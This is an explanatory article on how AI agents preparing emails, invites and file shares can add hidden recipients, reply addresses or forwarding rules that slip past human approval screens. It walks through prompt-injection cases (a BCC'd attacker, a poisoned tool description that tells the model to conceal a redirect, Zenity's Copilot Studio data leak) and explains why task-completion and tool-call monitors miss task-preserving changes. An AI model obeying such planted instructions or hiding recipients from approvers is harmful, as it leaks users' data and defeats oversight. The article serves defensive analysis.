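# Hidden recipients, permissions and other metadata in messages that AI agents prepare for approval

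## How an agent prepares a message and where its metadata can be changed

An AI agent is a language model that can act through connected tools, such as a mail account, a calendar or a file store. When a user asks an agent to email a report, the agent finds the file, writes the message and fills in the addresses. A sent email can't be reliably recalled, so many products ask a person to approve the message before it goes out. A staged action is an email, invitation, file share or settings change that is waiting for approval. The approval screen is what the person sees when deciding, such as a card in a chat, a dialog box or a draft open in a mail program.

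Metadata fields are the parts of a staged action, other than its visible text, that decide who receives it, who can open it, where replies go or what happens later. In an email, they include the reply address and the blind carbon copy (BCC) list, which names recipients the others cannot see. Calendar invitations have guest lists, and shared files have permissions. A message can read exactly as the user wanted and still reach a stranger if somebody has changed one of these fields.

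### Tool calls and the programs behind them

A language model only produces text, so to get an email sent it writes a tool call, a structured request made of a tool's name and a set of arguments. Each argument is a named value, such as the subject line or the list of BCC addresses. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the model emits the request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts, but never the tool's code.

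Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide an agent's cycle into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, may retrieve documents, may reason about a plan, and generates a tool call. The surrounding software then executes the call and returns the result to the agent's context, the running text the model works from. Products that ask for approval do so after the agent generates the call and before the software executes it.

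Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. The user works in an application called the host, which runs a client that connects to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the client requests a list of the server's tools and receives their names, descriptions and input schemas. To use a tool, the client sends a call containing the tool's name and arguments.

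Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host enforces the consent requirements, so the approval screen normally comes from the host rather than the server. The protocol mandates no particular interface. It recommends, but does not require, that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server and that a person always be able to refuse. OpenAI's API, for example, requests approval by default before any data is sent to an MCP server. The request includes the tool and its arguments, and each approval covers one call. Developers who trust a server can turn approvals off.

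### The report to the supervisor

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, use a small example that is worth filling out. A user asks an agent to send a report to their supervisor. Something the agent reads along the way contains a planted instruction, and the agent sends the report to the supervisor and to an attacker as well. Suppose the attacker's address goes into the BCC field. The staged call then looks like this:

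| Argument | Value | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| To | supervisor@company.example | Yes |
| BCC | attacker@outside.example | No |
| Subject | Third-quarter report | Yes, with the wording left to the agent |
| Body | A two-line note saying that the report is attached | Yes, with the wording left to the agent |
| Attachment | Q3-report.pdf | Yes |

The planted instruction is an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction in content an agent reads that the agent follows as if its user had given it. It could be in the report itself, or in an old email that the agent opened to find the supervisor's address. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the agent keeping everything in a single context. Separators mark where the user's request and a stranger's email begin, but the model processes everything as continuous text, so it can treat untrusted text as an instruction.

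Filtering out everything that looks like an order would not solve this, because it could also remove instructions the user wants the agent to follow. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks for the completed report to be sent to an address printed below the request. That request is just material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

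The table closely resembles real tools. The drafting tool in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail takes To, CC and BCC lists, a subject, plain and formatted versions of the body, attachments, the ID of a message to reply to, and a switch for the user's signature. All of these are optional, so a call is well formed with or without a BCC address.

The host then shows the call, the person approves it, and the client passes it to the tool. The tool's code builds the email and gives it to the mail service, which adds its own settings and delivers it. Rules stored in the mailbox continue to act after delivery. A metadata field can change at four points along this route, and an approval screen is more useful at some of them than at others.

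### When the model writes the arguments

In the supervisor example, the change happens at this stage, when the model writes the attacker's address into the call before the person sees anything. The host has the whole call, so an approval screen can show the change in full. If the person never sees the BCC line, the cause is the screen's design or the person's inattention.

Some agents create a draft in one call, which includes the recipients' addresses, and send it in a second. According to Google's documentation, Gmail's send method sends an existing draft to the recipients in its To, CC and BCC headers. If the host asks for approval only at the second call and shows only that call's arguments, the person may see a reference to a draft but no recipients. To show them, the host has to fetch the draft and display it.

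The person also may not get a prompt at the first call. MCP tools can carry hints about how risky they are, and Google notes that clients can use these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, though most treat them as untrusted. Google labels its Gmail drafting tool as non-destructive and as not interacting with outside parties, which is reasonable for a tool that sends nothing. But in a host that relies on the hints, the agent may add the BCC address to the draft without asking for confirmation, so the person's only chance to approve it is when they review the finished draft.

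### When the tool's own code runs

Suppose no one has planted anything and the model writes a tool call with the supervisor in To and nothing in BCC. The person approves it. The tool's code then adds a BCC address when it builds the email.

An approval screen built from the tool call cannot show an address that code adds after the approval decision, because the address is not in the call. The model cannot detect the address either, because it never sees that code.

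postmark-mcp, a package on the public software registry npm, let agents send email through the mail company Postmark. The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 added one line of code that BCC'd every email to an outside address. The previous fifteen versions had worked properly. Postmark confirmed the hidden BCC and said that it had nothing to do with the package, whose author was impersonating the company. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week. Its estimate of about 300 affected organisations is much less certain, because Koi guessed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use.

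OpenAI's rules for developers require submitted tools to behave exactly as their names, descriptions and inputs indicate, with no hidden side effects. But users can't confirm that a tool's code follows this rule by reading its name, description and inputs on a screen. Nor can they rely on the tool's clean record, because OpenAI warns that MCP servers may change what their tools do unexpectedly. For example, postmark-mcp had fifteen good versions before a harmful one.

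A partial solution is for the tool to create only a draft, which the person can open in the mail program to see the recipients the tool actually wrote. Gmail's drafting tool returns a link for this purpose. Its output format also has a field for BCC recipients, but according to Google's description, the tool fills in only the link and two identifiers. If the server may be dishonest, a list it returned would be weaker evidence than the draft, because the list could be false. The same server could also change the message if it later sends it. This process still lacks a binding, a technical guarantee that the action executed is exactly the one the person approved. A host can ensure that it passes on the approved call unaltered, but it can't ensure that the server's code executes the call as approved.

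### When the service applies its defaults

Mail and file services fill in whatever a call leaves out. The settings in Google's *REST Resource* for Gmail sending addresses include a display name, a signature, an optional outside server that relays the mail, and a reply address. If a reply address is set, Gmail puts it in the Reply-To header of mail sent from the sending address; otherwise it generates no such header.

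In the supervisor example, somebody could have changed the stored reply address beforehand. Even if nobody tampered with the call and the tool works as described, the supervisor would receive the report from the right person, press Reply, and send the answer to the wrong address. The call's arguments would not show the change, because Gmail's drafting tool has no argument for a reply address.

An approval screen could in principle show metadata that the service adds, but only if the host retrieves the service's settings or displays the message as the service will send it. A screen built only from the tool call's arguments will always omit this metadata.

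Default settings can also send a hidden recipient more content, even if no one has tampered with them. When a draft is a reply, Google combines the new text with the body of the original message. The approved arguments may contain only two lines of text, but an attacker in the BCC field also receives the earlier message below them.

### Later, through a standing rule

A standing rule is a stored setting that keeps acting on later messages without further approval. The usual example is a forwarding rule. Suppose a user's report goes only to the supervisor, with every field as the user wanted. When the supervisor replies the next morning, the rule forwards a copy of the reply to an outside address.

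The approval screen for the report has no change to show, since nothing in that email has changed. The person's real chance to catch the rule came earlier, when the rule was itself a staged action and an approval screen, if there was one, could have shown it. A host could in principle list the account's active rules beside every outgoing message, although the list would describe the account rather than the action awaiting approval. The altered reply address is also a standing rule, because one change affects every later email from that address.

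Agents with a memory can store rules in it. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice containing a planted instruction to save a rule in the agent's memory, under which the agent sends the attacker a copy of every invoice. Deleting the original invoice may not stop this, and the stored rule may later enter the agent's context as trusted guidance. However, the agent can act on its memory only by writing new tool calls, so the attacker's address has to appear in the arguments each time, where a screen can show it to the approver. A forwarding rule in the mail service, by contrast, sends copies without any tool call.

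### Why a hidden recipient passes two common checks

Software, as well as people, can check an agent's work. It commonly checks which tools the agent used or whether the agent did what the user wanted. Chang and colleagues, from the University of New South Wales, ETH Zurich and Microsoft, sort prompt injections along nine dimensions, two of which explain why a BCC address gets past both checks.

The first of these is the intended effect. An attack is tool-selection manipulation if it seeks to add, remove, replace or reorder actions in the workflow the user authorised. It is content-only manipulation if it leaves the actions alone and seeks to change only their arguments or the text of the response. An attack that does both counts as tool-selection manipulation. The other dimension is completion of the original task. A task-disrupting attack aims to leave the user's task unfinished or wrongly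 done. A task-preserving attack aims to have the task completed correctly while also causing an unauthorised effect, and that added effect is a task-preserving change. Applied to the report, the two distinctions give four cases:

| | Task preserving | Task disrupting |
|---|---|---|
| Content-only | One email goes to the supervisor, with the attacker in BCC | One email goes out, with the attacker in To in place of the supervisor |
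| Tool-selection | The supervisor gets the email, and the agent sends a second one to the attacker | The agent uploads the report to a public folder and emails nobody |

A monitor that checks only the agent's tool calls and whether the task was completed would miss the BCC. The user's request requires two calls, one to read the file and one to send an email, and the agent makes exactly those two, in that order. The supervisor also receives the report, with the right file attached, so both checks pass. Each of the other three cases fails at least one check, because a second email or an upload is an unexpected call, and the task is unfinished if the supervisor doesn't receive the report.

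The labels record what the attacker intends, so an attack designed to preserve the task is still labelled task-preserving even if the agent fails to send the report. They also depend on which actions the system provides. If a mail program had a separate tool for adding a recipient, adding the same BCC address would need an extra call, which a check on tools might catch. The labels don't apply to the postmark-mcp package because it injected nothing into the model's context, although it had the same effect on the recipient list.

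Chang and colleagues also labelled six publicly documented attacks, and only one combined content-only manipulation with task preservation. That attack poisoned the memory of Microsoft's M365 Copilot through a document the user had asked Copilot to summarise, and it did not change a recipient field. The six cases were picked for their variety, so they are weak evidence of how common the combination is.

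To catch the BCC address, a defence must compare each argument with what the user authorised. This is easy enough when the user has named one recipient and the call contains two. It is harder when the user says to send the report to everyone on the project list, because the agent must take the addresses from a document that an attacker may have been able to edit. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook them.

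## What approval screens show and what they leave out

A person approving a staged action can check whether the task called for each recipient, which many automated checks don't do. They can only check the fields that the screen shows. The Model Context Protocol's advice to show users a tool's inputs dates from its November 2024 version, and the wording is the same in the July 2026 version. The stated reason is to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning data sent to a destination the user never chose.

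Vendors' help pages give far more detail about when an approval screen appears than about what it shows. Reviewers and training material fill some of the gaps, but for most metadata fields, vendors don't make clear whether the screen shows them. The screens also change every few months, so any description of them needs a date.

### What the products put on the screen

ChatGPT can send email through a connected Gmail or Outlook account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* mentions an approval card that describes the app and the proposed action, with buttons to allow or deny it, but does not list the card's fields. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a test in June 2026, the day after the sending feature appeared. A dialog box explained the action and offered Allow and Deny, but the reviewer had to click Details to see the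 exact email. The reviewer sent the email to their own work address, so the test didn't need a Cc or Bcc line, and the review doesn't mention one.

OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* advises users to confirm the intended mailbox and recipients before approving a message from a shared mailbox. This suggests that ChatGPT shows the recipients somewhere before sending, but it is unclear whether they appear on the card or under Details.

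Mistral's agent, Work, stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in a connected system. In *Safety and approvals*, Mistral warns users to verify the recipients, subject, content and destination before they click Continue. Work also lists every tool call in the chat with its inputs, outputs and a status such as "pending", and users can expand each call. A BCC address written by the model should therefore appear in this documented list, but it is less clear whether the approval prompt shows the address before the user expands anything.

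Microsoft has published the most about its approval screens. Its agent Copilot Cowork sends emails, schedules meetings and creates documents for Microsoft 365 users. *Use Cowork*, Microsoft's preview documentation from April 2026, describes an approval dialog that varies with the action. The dialog shows a rich preview of the content for some actions, such as a draft email, a Teams message or a meeting, and a summary for others. A "Show parameters" control opens the technical details, and medium- and high-risk actions carry a risk label. For Outlook mail rules, Cowork shows a card with exactly what the rule will do.

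Microsoft's training unit *Explore how Cowork works* adds that the approval dialog for an email shows "the full content", and that sharing a document also typically pauses for approval. "Full content" could mean the whole message with every header, or only the body text. As of August 2026, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* says that users are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf and must verify that "recipients, content, and other parameters are correct". However, users can verify only the parameters they can see.

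Microsoft 365 users can also draft and send email from Copilot Chat, without Cowork. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice to administrators, the user can edit the draft's content, change its recipients, send it from the chat or open it in Outlook. A user who can change the recipients can presumably see them, but the notice does not distinguish between To, Cc and Bcc.

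According to Microsoft, before Copilot creates an inbox rule, it shows a summary with the rule's condition, its action, and a statement that the rule applies only to future emails. Microsoft lists moving, categorising and deleting messages as the actions. It doesn't mention forwarding, so it's unclear whether Copilot can create a forwarding rule this way.

Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (September 2026) describes an interactive preview card on which users of the Gemini assistant can review, edit and confirm an email or meeting. Because the card is editable, a user can delete one unwanted address without rejecting the whole message. However, Google does not name the individual fields on the card.

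Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says that the company's agent for longer tasks is also designed to ask before it sends communications or modifies data, and that the user must review planned edits to shared documents. These products are changing quickly. In June 2026, Gemini could not send an email for the TechRadar reviewer. By November, Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* advertised an agent that drafts and sends emails, free in six countries.

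Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, manage attendees of calendar events, and share files in Google Drive. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains when Claude asks for approval of these actions, but not which fields the approval prompt shows. A user would have to send a test message with a Bcc address to find out whether the prompt shows that address.

Some documentation is more specific. GC AI, an assistant for lawyers, drafts emails that the user can open in a mail program. GC AI's *Email drafting* lists the fields on its draft card as To, CC/BCC, Subject and Body.

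### A summary in place of the values

In the abstract of a talk for a November 2026 conference of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, the security engineer Anusha Vajha argued that an approval screen can look like a security control without working as one (Vajha, 2026). If the screen offers only a tidy summary, the user may say yes without having seen the tool's arguments, the permissions involved or the effects that follow. The failures Vajha lists include vague prompts, missing arguments, and screens that summarise an action's intent without showing its impact. The abstract has no data on how common these failures are, but the design of prompts in several products shows how they can arise.

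If the model writes the summary, the planted instruction that put an attacker in the BCC field can also affect how the summary describes the email. In the supervisor example, the summary could accurately state that the third-quarter report is going to the supervisor but leave out the other recipient. Vajha planned to cover what should never depend on a model-generated summary alone. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly warns developers against relying on a language model to rate a request's risk if the model has read the same untrusted content, because an attacker could manipulate it into marking the request as low-risk.

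Developers of Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins can set the text of the confirmation prompt, and Copilot uses the tool's description if they don't. Either way, the text is written in advance, so it cannot reflect the particular call. Microsoft's example is a budget tool with a prompt to allow searching for budgets. A mail tool with an equivalent prompt to allow sending an email would show the same text whether or not an attacker was in BCC.

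When a plugin does more than retrieve data, Microsoft Copilot's prompt shows the data it is about to send alongside the developer's plain-language question. A BCC address in the call should therefore be on the screen. The user may still read the question and skip the data. A developer can make this more likely by carelessly writing a vague question or dishonestly writing a reassuring one.

On other platforms, the application's developer decides everything the user sees. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can pause for the user's confirmation before running a function. AWS explains that the service then sends the function's name and parameter values to the application, which asks the user a yes-or-no question. If that question doesn't show a BCC address, the developer left it out, since the application received the value.

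AWS also warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences, because this turns review into a formality. For a hidden recipient, the data source may be the most useful of these. An unfamiliar address looks much more suspicious if the screen shows that the agent took it from the body of an incoming email.

### Details out of sight

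Designers have a good reason to fold details away. A raw tool call can contain the whole body of a message, its formatting and several long identifiers, and few people would read all of that for each email. But when the visible summary looks normal, the user has little reason to open the details. In the supervisor example, a card could correctly announce an email to the supervisor with the report attached, while the BCC address is hidden under "Details" or "Show parameters".

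An approval screen can also include a value but leave it outside the visible area. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) described a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool made an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. The code editor Cursor displayed the call for approval but hid horizontal scrollbars by default. The user saw a short greeting, while the stolen history was off the screen, further along the same line. More generally, an attacker who controls text on an approval screen may be able to pad that text or make it look like part of the dialog.

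In that demonstration, the approval screen showed the changed recipient as a phone number. A user who did not know the right number by heart had nothing on the screen to compare it with.

### Names in place of addresses

Names are easy to recognise, but they don't identify a mailbox. If an approval screen shows only a supervisor's name, the user cannot tell the supervisor's work account from an outside account with the same display name. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft do not say in their approval documentation whether the prompt shows a name, an address or both.

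The approval screen matters more when the agent looks up the address itself. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) presents this lookup as a convenience. The user refers to colleagues by name, and Copilot pulls in recipients, thread history and meeting outcomes to prepare the message. The user may never have typed an address, so the approval screen is their first chance to see which one Copilot chose.

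A changed contact can also misdirect a later email. OpenAI's Outlook apps can create and update contacts if an organisation enables those actions. In principle, a planted instruction could make the agent save a new address under a familiar name, and a later email would show that name but go to the new address. The user would have a better chance of noticing when the agent changes the contact than when it sends the email, provided ChatGPT asks for approval of the change.

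A group address can also hide recipients. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* explains that users can put one in the To, Cc or Bcc field. If an approval screen shows only the group address, the field is accurate, but the user can't tell from it how many people will receive the message or whether any of them are outside the organisation.

### Values that are not in the tool call

A screen built from the tool call also omits whatever the mail service adds later, such as a stored reply address. The service can also determine how the sender appears to recipients. OpenAI notes that when a user asks ChatGPT to use a shared Outlook mailbox, Microsoft's mailbox permissions determine whether the message goes out as that mailbox or on its behalf. An administrator may have set those permissions long before. The same limit applies to calendar and file services, which have their own defaults.

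Some calls contain only a reference to the values. A tool that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished order, can return an identifier for the model to pass back in the next call. The Model Context Protocol's guidance favours opaque identifiers, which reveal nothing about what they stand for, because meaningful ones are easier to guess. This is sensible for security but makes approval harder. A host can follow the recommendation to show every input and still show the user a string of random characters. A call that sends a Gmail draft by its ID has the same problem.

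If a send stops halfway or its result is unclear, OpenAI tells users to check Outlook, including any copy of the sent message, before sending again. This check comes too late to prevent a disclosure, but it can reveal values that the service filled in and the approval card could not show.

### Drafts that the user sends from a mail program

Some agents only save a draft, which the user opens in Gmail or Outlook and sends. The compose window serves as the approval screen, and its contents come from the saved draft rather than the tool call.

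That advantage depends on how the window displays the recipient lines. It is unclear whether Gmail and Outlook show a filled Bcc line as soon as the user opens a saved draft, or fold Cc and Bcc into a shortened line until the user clicks on it. This may also differ between the web, desktop and mobile versions. Until somebody tests this with agent-saved drafts, it is safer to open the recipient fields before sending.

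Vargas says that every change is visible when Copilot writes directly in Outlook. The examples concern the message's text, tone and subject line, so this is weak evidence about the recipient fields. Not every user can count on moving a draft to Outlook, either. In 2026, a reader commenting on Vargas's post pointed to a known fault in which Copilot Chat users did not see the button for editing a draft in Outlook.

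If the user misses a Bcc address, later replies are unlikely to reveal it. Google explains that when recipients reply to all, people in Bcc do not see the reply. In the supervisor example, the supervisor's answer and everything after it would look ordinary.

### Approvals that never appear

All the large products have settings that let them skip some approval screens. These settings generally permit a kind of action, and a hidden recipient doesn't change the kind of action, so a message with one can be sent without an approval screen.

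| Product | When it asks | What can remove or combine prompts | What that covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Depends on the account, app and workspace | "Always allow" or "Allow all actions", where available | Later supported actions without repeated prompts |
| Claude with Google connectors | By default, before each action on the user's behalf | Auto mode | Actions that an automated check doesn't flag, unless the organisation requires approval |
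| Copilot Cowork, April 2026 | Before sensitive actions | "Don't ask again" | Similar actions in the same conversation |
| Copilot Cowork, April 2026 | Before sensitive actions | "Approve All" | All the approvals then pending |
| Mistral Work | Before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes | "Always allow" in the prompt | That function, for the session |
| Gemini Agent, May 2026 | Before sensitive actions and some others | "Confirm all" | All the tasks listed for review |

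Suppose the user in the supervisor example asks Mistral's agent to email a report, checks the draft carefully and chooses "Always allow". That choice approves the function for sending email for the rest of the session, as well as the email the user checked. If the agent later reads a document containing planted instructions in the same session, it can BCC an attacker on the next report without asking the user. Mistral recommends keeping manual approval for functions that send or change data until the user trusts the connection.

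AWS says lasting permissions move human judgement from the moment of the action to the moment of the grant. It advises developers to limit each one to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. Permission for a type of action with no limits on its parameters effectively removes human oversight of that type. Microsoft's phrase "similar actions" doesn't make clear whether Cowork would ask again if an email had a new outside recipient.

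OpenAI's settings have limits that the table doesn't show. Members of managed workspaces can't choose "Always allow" as a lasting permission, and the option isn't offered for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI lists sending an email and changing sharing settings among the actions that may need this review. "Allow all actions" is missing from the standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus, though it may be available for a single app or account. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT could not send emails automatically, but given the later settings, this may not hold for every account.

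Claude's Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve actions themselves can choose Manual, or set a tool to "Always ask" where that option is available. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members may let certain actions, including sending email and sharing files, run without a prompt. When Claude became able to send Gmail replies, 9to5Google noted that a reply could go out "sight-unseen" if the user had turned approval off.

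When users approve several actions together, they still see a prompt but give each action less attention. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers an earlier version of Google's agent, describes a choice between confirming tasks one by one and confirming them all at once. Cowork's "Approve All" works in much the same way. Either bulk option lets a user approve an email without looking at its recipients.

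Scheduled tasks may run when nobody is watching. Google advised Gemini Agent users not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended task. OpenAI notes that an action that works in a chat may need different authorisation or approval in a scheduled task. In Cowork, a user activating a scheduled prompt can run it at once to watch and approve its actions, but the documentation doesn't explain how approval works on later runs.

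Vendors also exempt some actions from approval. Microsoft Copilot requires confirmation for bulk changes to a mailbox, such as archiving or deleting, only when they affect more than five emails. Vargas describes standing instructions that let Copilot answer meeting invitations without asking each time, such as always accepting a manager's meetings when the user is free. Gemini Spark can make bulk changes to a user's private task list without confirmation. These exemptions don't add recipients to an outgoing email, and most are reasonable when considered individually.

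Actions exempted from approval because they seem harmless can still cause harm. Willison (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and that opening such a message could leak data to an attacker.

Tool developers can also switch off prompts. After a user consents to a Copilot plugin, Microsoft lets the developer skip later confirmations for a tool by marking it as read-only. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a dishonest developer marked a tool that sends data as read-only and Copilot accepted the label, the tool could run without a prompt.

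### Which fields each product shows

The table below covers the ordinary approval screen, which appears unless a saved permission removes it. "Shown" means the vendor documents that the first view includes the field or the effect of the setting. "Behind a click" means the user has to open further details to see it. No cell reads "not shown" because no vendor states that its screen omits any of these fields, and a field's absence from a help page is not evidence that the screen omits it.

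A few entries required interpretation. ChatGPT's entry for To relies on the TechRadar review, and the first dialog may also have named the recipient. Microsoft and Mistral both tell users to verify recipients and let them open the details of a call, so the table lists Cc, Bcc and guests under those details. These values may also be on the first view, but they can appear only if the agent's tool has an argument for them. Cowork's entry for forwarding rules is based on its detailed card for mail rules in general.

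| Field | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot Cowork | Mistral Work | GC AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | behind a click | not documented | not documented | shown | behind a click | shown |
| Cc | not documented | not documented | not documented | behind a click | behind a click | shown |
| Bcc | not documented | not documented | not documented | behind a click | behind a click | shown |
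| Reply-To | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| Guests | not documented | not documented | not documented | behind a click | behind a click | not documented |
| Event visibility | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| File role | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
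| Link access | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| Forwarding rule | not documented | not documented | not documented | shown | not documented | not documented |
| Document properties | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |

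## Email recipients and reply addresses

Every email has two sets of addresses. Mail programs display the ones in the header, the block of lines such as To, Cc and Subject above the text. Mail servers deliver to a separate list, which the sending program supplies with the message. The two lists usually match, but they don't have to. This makes blind copies possible and limits what an approval screen can guarantee about who will get a message.

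### The four address fields

*Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) defines the To, Cc, Bcc and Reply-To header fields. All four are optional, and each may appear only once in a message but can hold many addresses. To lists the main recipients. Cc, short for carbon copy, lists others who should receive the message even though it may not be directed at them. Bcc lists recipients whose addresses the others shouldn't learn. These three fields use the same format, and every address in them receives the message.

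The Reply-To field lists the address or addresses to which the author suggests sending replies. It doesn't affect where the original message is delivered. Without it, replies go to the From address by default.

| Field | Does this address get the message? | Can other recipients find it in their copy? | What happens when somebody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | Yes | Yes | "Reply all" usually includes it |
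| Cc | Yes | Yes | "Reply all" usually includes it |
| Bcc | Yes | No | Replies from the other recipients leave it out |
| Reply-To | No | Yes | The reply goes here instead of to From |

An attacker in Bcc therefore gets the current message, while an attacker in Reply-To gets the answer, if there is one.

### The list that mail servers deliver to

*SMTP* (Klensin, 2008) describes the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which mail servers use to pass messages along. The sending program first gives a return address for failure notices. It then names each recipient in a separate command, and the server accepts or refuses each one. The program sends the message, including its header, only after these steps. In one sample session, the sender names three recipients at the same company. The server refuses the one who has no mailbox there and accepts the message for the other two.

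The return address and the recipient commands make up the envelope. Mail servers use the envelope to deliver the message, much as a postal carrier delivers a letter without reading the names inside. Klensin writes that there is "no inherent relationship" between the envelope addresses and those in the header, and forbids servers from working out a message's final route from its header.

In the supervisor example, the envelope lists two recipients, the supervisor and the attacker, but the header on the supervisor's copy lists only the supervisor. This difference is no reason for the supervisor's mail server to reject the message. If the attacker's mailbox is on another system, the supervisor's server probably never receives the attacker's address.

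A receiving server can't treat a mismatch between the addresses in a message's header and those in its envelope as a warning sign, because legitimate mail often has one. A message to a mailing list has the list's address in its header, but the envelopes used to forward it contain the members' individual addresses. Klensin says receiving systems should not try to deduce one set of addresses from the other.

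The Bcc field is best understood as an instruction to the sending software. Klensin recommends that a mail program supply the envelope separately from the message. If it supplies only a message, the next program should copy every To, Cc and Bcc address into a recipient command and then delete the Bcc line. Klensin notes repeated problems with blind copies in systems that don't separate the envelope from the message early enough.

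The Bcc line on an approval screen is an instruction to the sending software to add hidden recipients to the envelope, the list of addresses used for delivery. The screen is accurate only if the software builds the envelope from the addresses shown and adds no others. Malicious software can add an address directly to the envelope, leaving no Bcc line for the screen to show.

Digital signatures don't reveal hidden recipients. Klensin argues that only end-to-end methods, such as signing the message body, provide real mail security. A signature can prove who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. But a hidden recipient gets the same text with the same valid signature, and adding that recipient changes nothing in the supervisor's copy.

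The 2008 documents remain the published standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains them, has prepared revisions of both. IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* showed the revisions waiting with its editors in May 2026. Klensin and Murchison's *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a companion document, was also waiting with the editors in November.

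### Why the other recipients can't see a blind copy

Resnick describes three ways of handling Bcc and leaves the choice to the software. The simplest is to remove the Bcc line from every copy. The second is to remove it from the copies sent to people in To and Cc but keep it in the copies sent to blind recipients, and some programs show each blind recipient only their own address. The third is to send a Bcc line with no addresses, so everybody can see that blind copies exist but not who received them.

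Under the first two, the supervisor's copy looks the same as a message that never had a blind recipient. Under the third, it contains one empty header line, which few people would look for or understand.

Mail systems can still reveal a blind recipient by accident. Servers add trace lines to the header as a message passes through, and these can optionally include the recipient's address. Klensin warns that this can expose blind recipients when a message has several recipients. A failed delivery can also reveal a blind recipient, because the failure notice goes to the return address and normally names the mailbox that failed, but an attacker with a working mailbox avoids this second risk.

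The useful evidence of hidden recipients is therefore on the sender's side. If the agent sends from the user's own mailbox, the copy in the Sent folder may keep its Bcc line. If it sends through a delivery company such as Postmark, the user can check the company's log, since the company needs every address to deliver the message.

Resnick also defines a little-used way to hide a recipient. Resending a message, which is different from forwarding it, leaves the original header unchanged and adds new fields, including Resent-To and Resent-Bcc. An approval screen for a tool that could resend mail would have to show those fields too, because the To and Cc lines would list only the original recipients.

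### When the model writes the wrong recipient

In April 2025, a security researcher showed that a tool can redirect email without handling any email itself. The researcher built an MCP server with a single tool that added two numbers. The tool's code was harmless, but MCP clients also pass each tool's description to the model, which uses it to determine when to call the tool. In this description, the researcher wrote that all mail sent through a separate, legitimate email tool had to go to an address the attacker controlled. The researcher presented this as a technical requirement and instructed the model to keep it from the user. The model sent the mail to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient.

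The attack works because most clients join the descriptions of all connected tools into one prompt. The model then treats all of it as trusted, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. The email tool ran exactly as its developer intended, and a review of its code would have found nothing wrong. The adding tool didn't need to run, so a log of the agent's calls could look like a user sending an ordinary email.

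The user had little chance of spotting the cause. In a related experiment, the researcher used the code editor Cursor, which showed that a tool existed but not its full description. Reading the description at installation wouldn't protect the user either, because clients can fetch descriptions again later and a server can supply a different one.

The redirection was easier to notice than the description that caused it. The model wrote the attacker's address into the email tool's recipient argument, so an approval screen that listed the arguments could have shown it. The real recipient also got nothing, which somebody would eventually notice. If the email tool accepted Bcc addresses, a description that asked for one instead would have caused a task-preserving change, because the real recipient would still have received the email, but the researcher didn't report trying that. The demonstration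 is one person's account of a small set-up, with no count of attempts or successes, so it shows that the redirection was possible but not how often it would work on current models.

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an attack that required only sending an email. The security company Zenity attacked a customer service agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents. Zenity copied the design of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and that Microsoft had promoted in a video. The agent read incoming customer emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right representative.

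Planted instructions in Zenity's email made the agent put the attacker's address in the To field of its outgoing message and fill the body with the contents of an internal file matching customers to the staff responsible for them. The file in the replica had about ten rows, and Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. A second email made the agent retrieve customer records from Salesforce, the sales database that Zenity had connected to the agent, and send those too.

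The agent started when the email arrived and sent its message within seconds without anyone's approval, so the case is not evidence of how well approval screens work. A reviewer would probably have had to notice the outside address in the To field and the table of customer data in the body. The address should have looked wrong to anyone who knew the agent's job, because it normally wrote to the company's own representatives. Reviewers of an agent that answers customers directly would have a harder task, since every address they see belongs to a stranger.

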